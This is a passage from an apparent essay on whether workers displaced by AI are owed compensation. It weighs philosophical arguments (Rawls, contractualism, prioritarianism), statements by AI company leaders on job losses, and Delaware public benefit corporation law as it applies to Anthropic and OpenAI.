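This is hard to deny. If translators had a right to continuing work, their clients would have a duty to keep buying translations they no longer wanted. But Mill was thinking of competitors who could try again, as a translator can after losing a contract to a colleague. A translator who loses a contract to AI may have no other contracts to bid for.

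A more modest objection is that years of training create expectations that society ought to respect. *Downward mobility and Rawlsian justice* (Persad, 2017) discusses an example from the philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh. Betty borrows $100,000 to train as a surgeon, and then the government sets up a national health system that pays surgeons much less. Hsieh thinks fairness requires that Betty at least be able to repay the loan.

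Persad disagrees, relying on the political philosopher John Rawls's *difference principle*, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. If lower pay for surgeons gives the poorest patients better access to medicine, then keeping Betty's pay high would be unjust, and her expectation, however sincere, was never legitimate. Persad thinks society may regret Betty's loss, and even apologise for it, without owing her compensation.

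Allen Buchanan, another philosopher, objects that people can't plan their lives if their expectations can lose legitimacy overnight. Persad answers that people still train as surgeons even though an illness or a family duty could end their careers. That is a good reply to the worry that nobody would train, but Betty would still have to repay the loan.

It may also matter who created the expectation. In *Justifying compensation for frustrated legitimate expectations*, Alexander Brown argues that public bodies should be liable when they create legitimate expectations and then frustrate them. On this view, a government that had urged students to learn programming might owe them something. AI companies made developers no such promise. The expectation also weakens as warnings accumulate, so a student who chose computer science in 2015 has a better claim than one who chose it in 2026.

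### The argument from past progress

It seems inconsistent for today's programmers to demand protection from job losses. They wear machine-made cloth and dial their own calls, and none of them has compensated a weaver or a telephone operator for a lost job. Their own software also put travel agents and filing clerks out of work.

They are inconsistent if they want to stop the technology, but it is less clear that they must also accept the loss without help. People still use railways built by men who died for lack of safety equipment, but that doesn't mean railway workers today should do without helmets. The argument also applies poorly to a graduate who has never automated anyone's job.

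Rawls had a more basic objection to justifying one person's loss by other people's gains, which he called the separateness of persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that adding everyone's gains and losses into a single total ignores the fact that each person has their own life to live. Someone who endures a hard year of training for a better job gets the reward later, but a weaver who went hungry in 1830 got nothing from the higher wages of 1900.

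Mill took a similar view of machinery in *The Principles of Political Economy*. He argued that mechanical inventions benefit workers in the end, but that governments still had a duty to relieve the harm to people living at the time, whom he described as "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity". If investment in machinery ever went so fast that it seriously reduced the funds for employing workers, he wanted legislators to slow it down. He thought governments should look after those who lose out, although he denied that competitors have a right to be shielded from losing.

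### The cost of delay

Suppose AI research will lead to a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. If a government holds AI back for two years to protect jobs, and the drug arrives two years late, 20,000 people die who would have lived. Nobody can name these patients yet, but they are as real as the programmers whose jobs the government protected, and losing a life is worse than losing a career.

This argument is strong wherever saving the jobs would delay the drug. Drug researchers depend on software, so restricting coding tools might well slow them down. But they could use such tools without every bank and retailer dismissing its programmers. The argument is weakest for pure mathematics, where it is hard to think of anyone who would have suffered if OpenAI had spread its October results over two years.

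Delay can also help people, because workers suffer less when an occupation shrinks slowly. And the harm from delay is no reason to refuse compensation, since paying a former programmer delays a drug only if the money would otherwise have gone into research.

### Choosing without knowing one's occupation

The fourth premise resembles Rawls's best-known thought experiment, the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes free and equal people agreeing on principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their personal characteristics or what they will want from life. Like people facing McCloskey's choice between a poor society without innovation and a rich one with it, they would be very unlikely to ban labour-saving inventions.

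Philosophers disagree about what kind of society people would choose if they did not know their own place in it. *Original position arguments* contrasts Rawls with the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people in complete ignorance should treat every outcome as equally likely and choose the society with the highest average utility. Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible.

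Rawls's principle may offer developers very little, though one might expect it to protect displaced workers better than Harsanyi's. Rawls accepted that free trade could justly hurt an industry if it was good for the least advantaged, though he added that its effects should not go unchecked. Persad extends this to truck drivers who lose their jobs to self-driving trucks. He thinks they have a claim to some place in the economy, but not to the same place for life, and that giving them preference for other jobs would be unfair to immigrants, recent graduates and people in worse jobs. Rawls later defined the least advantaged as people who are born into the poorest group and stay there, so a programmer whose pay halves in mid-career isn't one of them.

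Persad's conclusion assumes a society that already guarantees everyone basic liberties, a decent minimum and fair opportunities, which limits how badly off a displaced worker can become. Few workers today have all of these guarantees. The philosopher Howard Nye argues that Rawls's theory, and even Robert Nozick's right-wing theory of property, require political action against the effects of technological displacement. The measures he discusses, which include a universal basic income and more public spending on education, would help people whether or not they had lost a job to a machine, so he may disagree with Persad less than it seems.

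In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, Parr (2022) asks how people would insure themselves against losing their work to machines if they all had the same money to spend and knew the average risk but not their own. Parr adapts this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, and expects that people would want both a replacement income and help finding new work. If Parr is right, people who didn't know their occupation would choose a society with both innovation and this insurance, not just innovation.

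### Adding up gains and losses

Three common ethical theories lead to different conclusions about the same loss. In a milder version of the 1,000-person example, 10 people each lose $60,000 instead of $65,000 and get no compensation, while the other 990 still gain $1,000 each.

A *utilitarian* adds up everyone's welfare. With logarithmic utility, the winners gain 9.85 in total and the losers lose 9.16, so a utilitarian narrowly accepts the technology.

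A *prioritarian* also adds up welfare, but gives more weight to people who are worse off. The 10 losers end up the poorest, and giving their losses 8 percent more weight is enough to reverse the conclusion.

According to the *contractualist* philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. To judge whether someone could reasonably reject a rule, a contractualist compares individual complaints one by one instead of adding up different people's gains. Each loser can complain of losing $60,000. If society blocked the technology, each of the 990 winners could complain only of missing $1,000. So the losers can reasonably reject a rule that allows the technology without compensation. But they can't reasonably reject one under which each winner pays about $606 to restore the losers' incomes and still ends up about $394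 better off.

By the same method, a programmer can't reject AI research that will save a patient's life, because dying is a heavier burden than losing a career. But the programmer could reject a rule that excused everyone else from helping, if helping would burden each of them only a little.

Refusing to add up different people's gains has strange results in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Derek Parfit in which Blue and a million other people will all die at 30 without treatment. One treatment would let Blue live to 70 but do nothing for the others, while another would let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue has the most to lose, so a strict contractualist has to choose 40 extra years for Blue over five for everyone. Parfit thought this conclusion was clearly false. If he was right, substantial gains for enough people can outweigh one person's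 larger loss. That helps the case for AI that extends millions of lives more than the case for AI that makes translation cheaper.

### Prospects and outcomes

So far the contractualist has compared how people fare in the end. Some contractualists instead compare people's prospects beforehand, and whether the argument from ignorance works depends largely on which comparison we use.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging by prospects. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine:

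- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children in full health but is certain to fail 1,000 others, whose names are already known.

About 1,000 children die with either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3, but Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to each child and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 on average, so someone who cared only about one particular child would pick Vaccine 2. Whatever happens afterwards, we could tell each child that choosing Vaccine 2 was in their interest at the time, but we could not say the same of Vaccine 3 to the 1,000 children it was certain to fail.

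The technology in the milder example could resemble either vaccine, depending on whether people know in advance who will lose. If everyone has a 1 percent chance of losing $60,000 and a 99 percent chance of gaining $1,000, a person with logarithmic utility values that gamble at about $69 a year, so the technology is permissible when judged by people's prospects. But if everyone knows that the 10 losers will be the translators, the translators can object. The table shows what each view implies about introducing the technology without compensation.

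| View | Everyone runs the same risk | Everyone knows who will lose |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Accept | Accept |
| Prioritarian, judging by outcomes | Reject | Reject |
| Contractualist, judging by outcomes | Reject | Reject |
| Contractualist, judging by prospects | Accept | Reject |

Companies can usually tell which professions a product threatens, so the right-hand column fits most decisions about particular AI products. The left-hand column fits better if the question is whether to allow labour-saving inventions in general. A defender of AI could then say, as Rawls did about free trade, that people who accept a rule must accept its consequences. But people could have chosen a better rule, under which the winners compensate the losers. That would raise the value of each person's prospects from $69 to about $390 a year.

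Rüger objects that Frick's approach depends too much on ignorance. Imagine 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will shoot either at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, whose flying glass will disfigure the hostages and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, Frick's approach implies that we should save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed when the villain shoots at the weak box. That gives each an expected well-being of about 9.6, which is better than 9.5, so letting the villain kill whoever is in the weak box is acceptable under Frick's approach. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make killing someone acceptable.

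If Frick's approach allowed this kind of ignorance, a company could avoid complaints by not finding out which occupations its product will hurt. Frick partly answers this problem by considering how much effort people can justifiably be expected to spend on finding out. An AI company can estimate which occupations are exposed with little effort, and Anthropic already publishes such estimates.

Judging by outcomes avoids that problem but seems to forbid too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses the example of aircraft that occasionally drop debris. Sooner or later a piece will badly injure someone on the ground, and that person will have a stronger complaint than any passenger who has to give up flying. A society that reasoned this way would have to ban air travel, and probably most inventions that have ended someone's career.

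Endörfer's answer is to compensate the victims. In one example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from air travel, loses an arm to falling debris. His risk was one in a million, and it would take $500,000 to make up for the injury. Judged by people's prospects before the accident, paying everyone at risk 50 cents in advance is as good as paying Jeb $500,000 afterwards. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that the 50 cents had settled the matter. If victims receive full compensation, flying is permissible even when judged by outcomes.

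For the 1,000 people, the equivalent of the 50 cents would be to pay each of them $600 in advance and give nothing more to the 10 who lose $60,000. Cautious people would prefer insurance. Someone with logarithmic utility, for example, would want about $907 to take the risk without it. Endörfer doubts that this caution is enough to defend the approach based on prospects, since a small extra payment would make up for a tiny risk. But a 1 percent chance of losing most of one's income is not tiny, and in the case of AI both kinds of contractualist have good reason to want compensation for those who actually lose. Mathematicians are a harder case for the approach based on outcomes, because money may never fully replace the chance to make a discovery.

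### Consent and democratic decisions

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment, and nobody asked actual translators and programmers whether they agreed to the risk. Persad argues that in a just society, democratic debate protects people from nasty surprises. For example, a legislature has to discuss a fuel tax before imposing it, which gives commuters time to argue against it or prepare. But OpenAI could release ChatGPT without a vote, so workers weren't guaranteed that time.

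Persad sees no decisive difference between changes policymakers cause and changes they fail to prevent. On that view, a government that leaves AI companies alone has made a choice it should be able to justify to the people who lose. A referendum wouldn't be enough to justify it, since voters in the 1,000-person example would probably approve the technology by 990 to 10.

Requiring each worker's consent would go too far. Businesses don't need their rivals' permission to sell something better, and giving every profession a veto would have stopped the power loom and the dial telephone. Workers' lack of consent is a better reason to decide publicly how to share the costs than to let any one group stop the technology.

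### Code and proofs that AI learned from

A power loom could replace a weaver without containing a thread of that weaver's cloth. AI is different, because language models learned to program largely from code that programmers had published, and they learned to write proofs partly from mathematicians' papers. This may give the people who wrote the code and proofs a claim that weavers never had:

1. The models could not do the work without what these people made.
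2. Most of them published it to help other people, and had no idea that it would help to build their replacement.
3. People who supply an essential part of a profitable product should get a share of the profit.

One reply is that all knowledge builds on other people's work. A beginner who learns from a stranger's code owes the stranger nothing, even after becoming a better programmer and taking the stranger's clients. Mathematicians use one another's theorems for free. Many programmers also released their code under licences that let anyone use it, including companies, although some of these licences require users to give credit or share their own changes.

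The reply shows that learning from published work isn't theft in itself, but it is less convincing about scale. A beginner who learns from published code becomes one more programmer, who may publish code in turn, while a model can compete at once with everyone it learned from. People may have been willing to share freely because no single reader could do that. Nozick's theory includes a related condition, borrowed from John Locke, that anyone who takes something from the common stock must leave "enough and as good" for others. Training a model leaves the code and proofs available, but it may not leave their authors as good a chance to earn a living from the same skills.

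Even if people are owed payment for the work a model learned from, the payments wouldn't match the losses. Suppose 50 million people wrote the code that a model learned from, and the company pays them a tenth of its $50 billion annual revenue. Each would get $100 a year. A retired programmer who published a lot of code would deserve more than that despite losing no job, while a graduate who can't find a first job may be owed nothing because they never published any code.

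Mathematicians have always given theorems away, so they would more naturally claim credit than money for what AI models learned from their work. But credit is also hard to assign, because removing any one person's papers from the training data would hardly change the model. The contribution is collective, and it extends far beyond the displaced professions because the models also learned from novels, recipes and arguments on the internet. The fact that models learned from people's work is therefore a stronger argument for sharing AI's profits with the public than for a special payment to programmers.

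### Well-paid losers

Many people will find it hard to feel sorry for software developers. The Pennsylvania study found a long-run loss of 25 percent. A developer on the median salary who lost that much would still earn $102,000, twice the American median. Parr points out that unemployment is a more serious threat to low-skilled workers even when their risk of it is the same.

How much this matters depends on the theory and on who gains. Suppose 10 developers each fall from $136,000 to $102,000, and the other 990 people earn $50,000. With logarithmic utility, total welfare rises if each of the 990 gains more than about $146 a year. Gains of that size would total less than half of the $340,000 the developers lose. A prioritarian would accept even smaller gains. If the 990 were instead shareholders on $1 million a year, they would need to gain about $2.9 million between them to make up for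 the developers' losses. Developers' high pay is therefore a good reason to care less about their losses when poorer customers benefit, but not when richer investors do.

A contractualist would give less weight to the developers' wealth. Even after adjusting for the difference in income, each developer's loss of $34,000 reduces welfare nearly 100 times as much as missing a gain of $146. High pay also doesn't affect a claim based on the use of someone's code, since a company that owes a person money owes it whether the person is rich or poor. Young people who can't get a first job in software don't have a developer's salary to fall back on.

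Mathematicians are privileged in another way, because the public pays many of them to do work they love. Parr cites an argument by the philosopher Richard Arneson that a right to meaningful work would arbitrarily favour people who care about job satisfaction over those who care about other things. A taxpayer who never had an interesting job might fairly ask why the state should compensate a professor for losing one kind of enjoyment. Losing their open problems therefore gives mathematicians a weak claim to public money, but a stronger case for asking companies to change how they release their results, since that would cost a company much less than replacing a salary.

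## Do the companies accept a duty to the workers they displace?

The companies that build AI may owe displaced workers something, in addition to anything society as a whole owes them. The companies' leaders have often talked about job losses since 2025, but they disagree about how many jobs will be lost and are vague about who should help.

### Forecasts of job losses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast of job losses from AI. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He wanted AI companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" this. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI* quotes him describing a possible future in which cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10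 percent a year, but a fifth of people have no job. That future might well count as benefiting humanity in aggregate, but it would plainly fail on the Pareto reading.

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. By May Amodei's tone on jobs had changed, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he was "changing the narrative".

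Other executives became less alarming at about the same time. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, describes two of them:

- Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said in February that AI would fully automate the tasks of accountants, lawyers and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. In June he explained that he expected AI to help these people with their tasks, not to replace them.
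- Sam Altman told an Australian bank's audience in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then than it had. His "intuitions were just off", he said.

In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in a post that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. He and Amodei could both be right, although Fortune (2026) saw a sharp tension between his argument and Amodei's warnings. McCrory was describing unemployment so far, and the five-year period in Amodei's warnings doesn't end until May 2030. Unemployment figures also miss much of the harm seen so far among young developers.

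The softer forecasts fit the evidence available in mid-2026 better than a prediction of imminent mass unemployment, but they are weaker evidence about 2028 or 2030. An executive who misjudged how fast employers would react in 2025 could also misjudge it in the other direction, and AI has improved considerably since these statements.

### Altman on augmenting people

In a post reported in Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, Altman also wrote that OpenAI wants to "augment and elevate" people, not to build "entities to replace them". He called "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long term, because people will find new and more fulfilling work. He added that those who don't want to work hard won't have to, and can still have an "amazing life of prosperity".

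This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems", since such systems need little help from people. The two statements are consistent only if people keep doing something valuable alongside these systems, or if OpenAI expects employers to keep staff whom a machine could outperform.

OpenAI also has limited control over whether its products augment people or replace them, because its customers decide. In the translation example, AI augmented every translator by halving the time needed to translate a manual, but translators as a group still lost almost 30 percent of their income. In a starker case, Neowin reports that the games company King laid off developers who had just finished building AI tools to design levels for Candy Crush. While they were building the tools, the developers were augmented in the sense that they were using AI to do more.

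Altman's statement therefore expresses an intention that a displaced programmer couldn't treat as a commitment. It would mean more if OpenAI said what it would do when customers used its systems mainly to cut staff.

### Olah at the Vatican

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research into the inner workings of AI models, used the strongest moral language. He spoke at the presentation of *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI that Pope Leo XIV published on 25 May 2026. Olah said that if AI displaces human labour on a very large scale, supporting those displaced "will be a moral imperative of historic proportions".

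In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) didn't specify who would have to act on the imperative to support displaced workers. He raised it as part of a duty to the global poor, and thought most discussion missed an even harder problem. A handful of rich countries develop nearly all advanced AI, and he knew of no mechanism for sharing its gains with everyone else. A translator in Nairobi could lose clients to a model made in San Francisco, but the American government would have little reason to tax the model's makers to help that translator.

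Olah said every leading laboratory, including Anthropic, works under commercial, geopolitical and personal pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, however sincere its staff may be. He asked for critics who don't face those pressures. If he is right, a company's belief that it treats workers fairly isn't good evidence that it does, and workers need some protection that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

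His condition that displacement happen "at very large scale" also leaves out the most immediate cases. A few hundred thousand missing developer jobs may not qualify, and the losses that mathematicians describe almost certainly don't. But a developer who can't find work isn't helped by other professions doing well.

### The defence that others would build it

A company might argue that refusing to build AI would save nobody's job, because a competitor would build it instead. Anthropic's founders hold the related view that their company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

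The argument that a competitor would have displaced the workers anyway has some force. Suppose a company releases a coding system in January, and employers use it to eliminate 10,000 developer jobs. If a competitor would have released an equally good system in July, each developer has lost six months of work because of the first company, or about $68,000 at median pay, rather than a whole career. If several companies were close behind, the difference might be a few weeks.

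But by the same reasoning, a company that blames job losses on its competitors can't take full credit for the benefits of AI. If a competitor would have built the system by July, the company gave its customers only six months of cheaper software.

The argument is also less convincing for jobs than for safety. A careful company might prevent a disaster that a careless one would cause, so which of them is ahead could matter a great deal. But a programmer loses as much to a carefully built coding system as to a carelessly built one that works equally well. To show that its lead benefits workers, a company would have to do something for them that its competitors wouldn't, such as releasing products more gradually or sharing its profits.

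Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responds to the defence that others would build a dangerous technology less safely in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026, posted as So8res). Writing about the risk of human extinction, he is unsure whether this makes it right to build the technology, but he is sure that anyone who does so takes on a greater responsibility to "change the circumstances" that force the choice. For jobs, this would mean working for an agreement that lets every company slow down together, since each can otherwise truthfully say that the others would carry on without it.

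Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. According to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), it suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. A slowdown could help workers a great deal, judging by the difference between Britain's bootmakers and its weavers. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz closely reads the company's stock-market filing and concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone. In the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

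### The defence that the companies have warned people

Amodei explicitly accepts one duty. In the May 2025 interview, he said the producers of the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest" about what is coming. Morris (2025) reported the interview as a call for the public and lawmakers to prepare. Anthropic has acted on this duty by publishing data on how people use Claude at work and by funding outside research on AI's economic effects.

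A warning is most useful to people who can still change their plans. A student can choose a different degree, and a developer with savings can avoid taking on a large mortgage. The warning helps much less if someone has already spent ten years learning a skill. Even the student needs to know which careers are safer, and Amodei's list of threatened fields included technology, finance, law and consulting, which make up much of what an ambitious graduate might choose instead.

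A mistaken warning can also harm students by steering them away from good careers. Amodei's forecast ranged from a crisis within a year to one by 2030, and executives changed their emphasis within about twelve months, so a student following their statements would have struggled to draw any conclusion.

The more often executives warn about job losses, the easier it also becomes to say that displaced workers took the risk knowingly and are responsible for the result. That seems fair to a student who had other good options and ignored the warning, but unfair to a mid-career developer who heard it too late. A company may also still owe something to workers it warned, just as a company that warns a town before polluting its river may still owe the town for the damage.

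### The defence that governments should share out the gains

OpenAI leaves sharing AI's prosperity largely to governments, with good reason. Only a government can tax people who gain from AI but aren't the company's customers, and few voters would want Altman or Amodei to decide who deserves an income.

AI companies may also earn too little of AI's total benefit to compensate the workers it displaces. In the translation example, the company that supplied nearly free drafts earned almost nothing. If AI companies keep only a few percent of the benefit, as innovators did in the late twentieth century, they couldn't compensate every displaced worker even if they gave up all their profits.

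This defence fails if the companies make it harder for governments to act. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which critics of Anthropic published in November 2026, accuses the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Its accusation is more about safety rules than taxes, but the same worry applies to redistribution. Anthropic itself told investors that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If it does, the people with most to lose from redistribution will also have more power to prevent it, so a company that leaves the matter to governments is relying on them to act before then.

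Even if governments are the right bodies to compensate workers, at present companies alone decide when to release a product, how much notice to give and how much to disclose about the jobs it is likely to affect.

### Whether automating all work is the goal

In *AI is not just coming for your job*, the campaign group PauseAI argues that companies are racing to automate every job and that this "is the stated goal" rather than a side effect. Its main evidence is OpenAI's phrase about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

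In its claim about every job on the planet, PauseAI mistakes OpenAI's definition of AGI for its mission. It also overstates the definition, which refers to "most" work, not all.

Still, the correction doesn't help workers much, because OpenAI does intend to build AGI. For software, Anthropic's own filing is better evidence than the phrase PauseAI chose. Nolan quotes the filing's statement that Claude models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do the company's research. Anthropic is first automating the work of its own programmers and researchers, who are among the most sought-after in the world.

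PauseAI wants to halt the most dangerous AI development until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. It says it isn't campaigning to save any particular job. A coding system that passed every safety test could displace just as many programmers as one that failed, so such a pause would give workers more time but wouldn't entitle them to anything afterwards.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

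Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Government describes as promoting its products as so good that they are bad. A forecast that AI can do half of entry-level office work frightens office workers, but it also gives their employers a reason to consider buying the product. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the economist Oliver Hart, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public".

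The warnings invite regulation and taxes and make the public more hostile, though they can also help sales. Anthropic told investors that its statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). McCrory, the company's head of economics, also published a post on unemployment that undercut the most dramatic version of the message, which would be odd if the aim were to exaggerate.

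Optimism can also be marketing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an August 2026 essay that it was surprising how much "doom" there was among AI developers, and that "the abundance of the future can be shared by everyone", which is a much weaker promise than saying it will be. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, thinks executives like Zuckerberg are treating public anger as a communication problem.

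A company's motives for forecasting job losses don't show whether the forecast is right. Its actions when helping workers would cost it money are much better evidence of whether it accepts a duty to them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made this point about Anthropic's whole mission, telling ABC News that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

### What Delaware law requires

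The law might impose a duty to displaced workers even if executives don't commit to one. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. The rules for such corporations don't apply to Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors must balance three things:

- the financial interests of the shareholders
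- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit named in the company's founding certificate

A developer who loses a job because an employer bought Claude seems clearly to be materially affected. The legal definition of a public benefit also includes economic benefits and reductions in economic harm. A company could therefore name protecting workers' incomes as its purpose, but Anthropic named the long-term benefit of humanity instead.

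The duty to balance is weak. Directors meet it if their decision is informed, they have no conflict of interest, and the decision isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose Anthropic's directors are considering a product that will probably displace 20,000 developers. They read a report on the likely losses, discuss it, conclude that the benefit to customers is greater, and approve the release. They have almost certainly done what the law requires, even if they offer the developers no help. If they had considered only shareholders, their decision would be open to challenge, but the law would still make it hard to hold them personally liable.

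The company must also give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has served the public benefit and the people it affects. The board chooses the goals and the standards for measuring progress, so it could always meet its goals by choosing easy ones. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its own rules require this.

Anthropic accurately says that the arrangement gives its board "legal latitude". The law gives directors more freedom to help workers at shareholders' expense, but very little obligation to do so. The freedom could still be valuable. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed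 other interests too. Anthropic's directors could likewise delay a profitable product to give workers time to adjust, and have a good legal answer to shareholders who complained.

### Whether a displaced developer could sue

A developer who loses work to Claude can't sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance the developer's interests. Under the Delaware Code, directors don't owe someone a duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. OpenAI's Charter claims a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, but under this law no individual member of humanity can enforce that duty against a director.

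Only shareholders who own enough shares, alone or together, can sue over the balance. They need 2 percent of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national stock exchange, either 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $965 billion valuation that Bloomberg Government reported in June, 2 percent of Anthropic would have been worth $19.3 billion. The listing in November made suing far easier by lowering the threshold to $2 million, but that is still almost 15 years' pay for a median developer.

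A thousand displaced developers could each buy $2,000 of shares and reach the threshold together. They would then have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision, and they would be very unlikely to succeed if millions of people want the product. Shareholders usually bring such cases on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to Anthropic, not the developers. The developers might have other legal claims that don't depend on a company's mission, for example against an employer that dismissed them without proper notice or a company that unlawfully copied their code.

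### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale, quoted by ABC News, Anthropic says it hopes to bring humanity "safely into an era" in which AI has enormous and perhaps decisive influence over what people do. Experts told ABC that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

Anthropic's filing includes job loss among the risks, which take up about 69,800 of its 240,000 words. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, complains that Anthropic lists job displacement and other harms only as possible costs to itself. For example, if angry workers persuaded a government to tax AI, the tax would reduce profits, so investors would want to know about it, but the workers' lost wages wouldn't cost the investors anything.

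This complaint is partly about what a prospectus is for. Companies publish one to tell buyers how they might lose money, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Workers' losses belong more naturally in the statement that Delaware law requires on the people a company affects. Chakravorti's criticism is stronger there, because he finds that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts instead of its results. He wants the company to publish a second document on the harms to everyone else. For developers, a useful version might estimate how many jobs customers had cut or left unfilled because of Claude, and report what had happened to the developers affected.

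The prospectus also shows who will decide what the mission means. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run the company until enough of them leave. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its mission, takes over after that, and until then the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic warned investors that shareholders may find it difficult to replace its directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Because shareholders have only limited ways to stop them, the founders have unusual freedom to protect displaced workers if they want to, but workers have no way to make them do so.

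### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can act against charities that abandon their purpose, agreed on certain conditions not to oppose the change. When directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee kept the power to halt a release.

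These conditions are stronger than anything in Delaware's general rules, but they are meant for dangers such as misuse of the technology. The loss of programming jobs would be hard to classify as a safety or security issue. If a product was safe but likely to displace 100,000 people, OpenAI's directors would presumably go back to ordinary balancing. A displaced worker could complain to an attorney general, who can act without owning shares, but the worker couldn't force the attorney general to do so.

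The foundation's control may also be weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, but employees threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Within days he was back and most of the board had gone. According to a June 2026 article in Fortune, three companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors, and one of the three ended in "spectacular failure". Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who wrote a paper on such arrangements with Idan Reiter, argues that OpenAI's restructuring doesn't solve the underlying problem.

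Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable mission by becoming a profit-seeking business. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, after former board members had testified that Altman misled them. The jury didn't have to decide whether OpenAI's products leave people better off, so its verdict isn't evidence that the company has kept its promise to benefit humanity. Musk had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars and helped write its first plans, so a programmer with no connection to the company would have an even weaker case.

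## Can the gains be used to compensate those who lose?

Even a company or government that wanted to compensate displaced workers would have to find them, decide how much to pay and raise the money. In the 1,000-person example, one levy on the 990 winners was enough. Real schemes have usually reached only some of the people who lost and made up only part of their loss.

### Insurance against lower pay

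Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's old wage for up to 26 weeks in most American states. It stops when the worker finds a new job, even if the new job pays much less. Years later, displaced workers in Pennsylvania were still earning 25 percent less, so most of their loss came after any benefits had ended.

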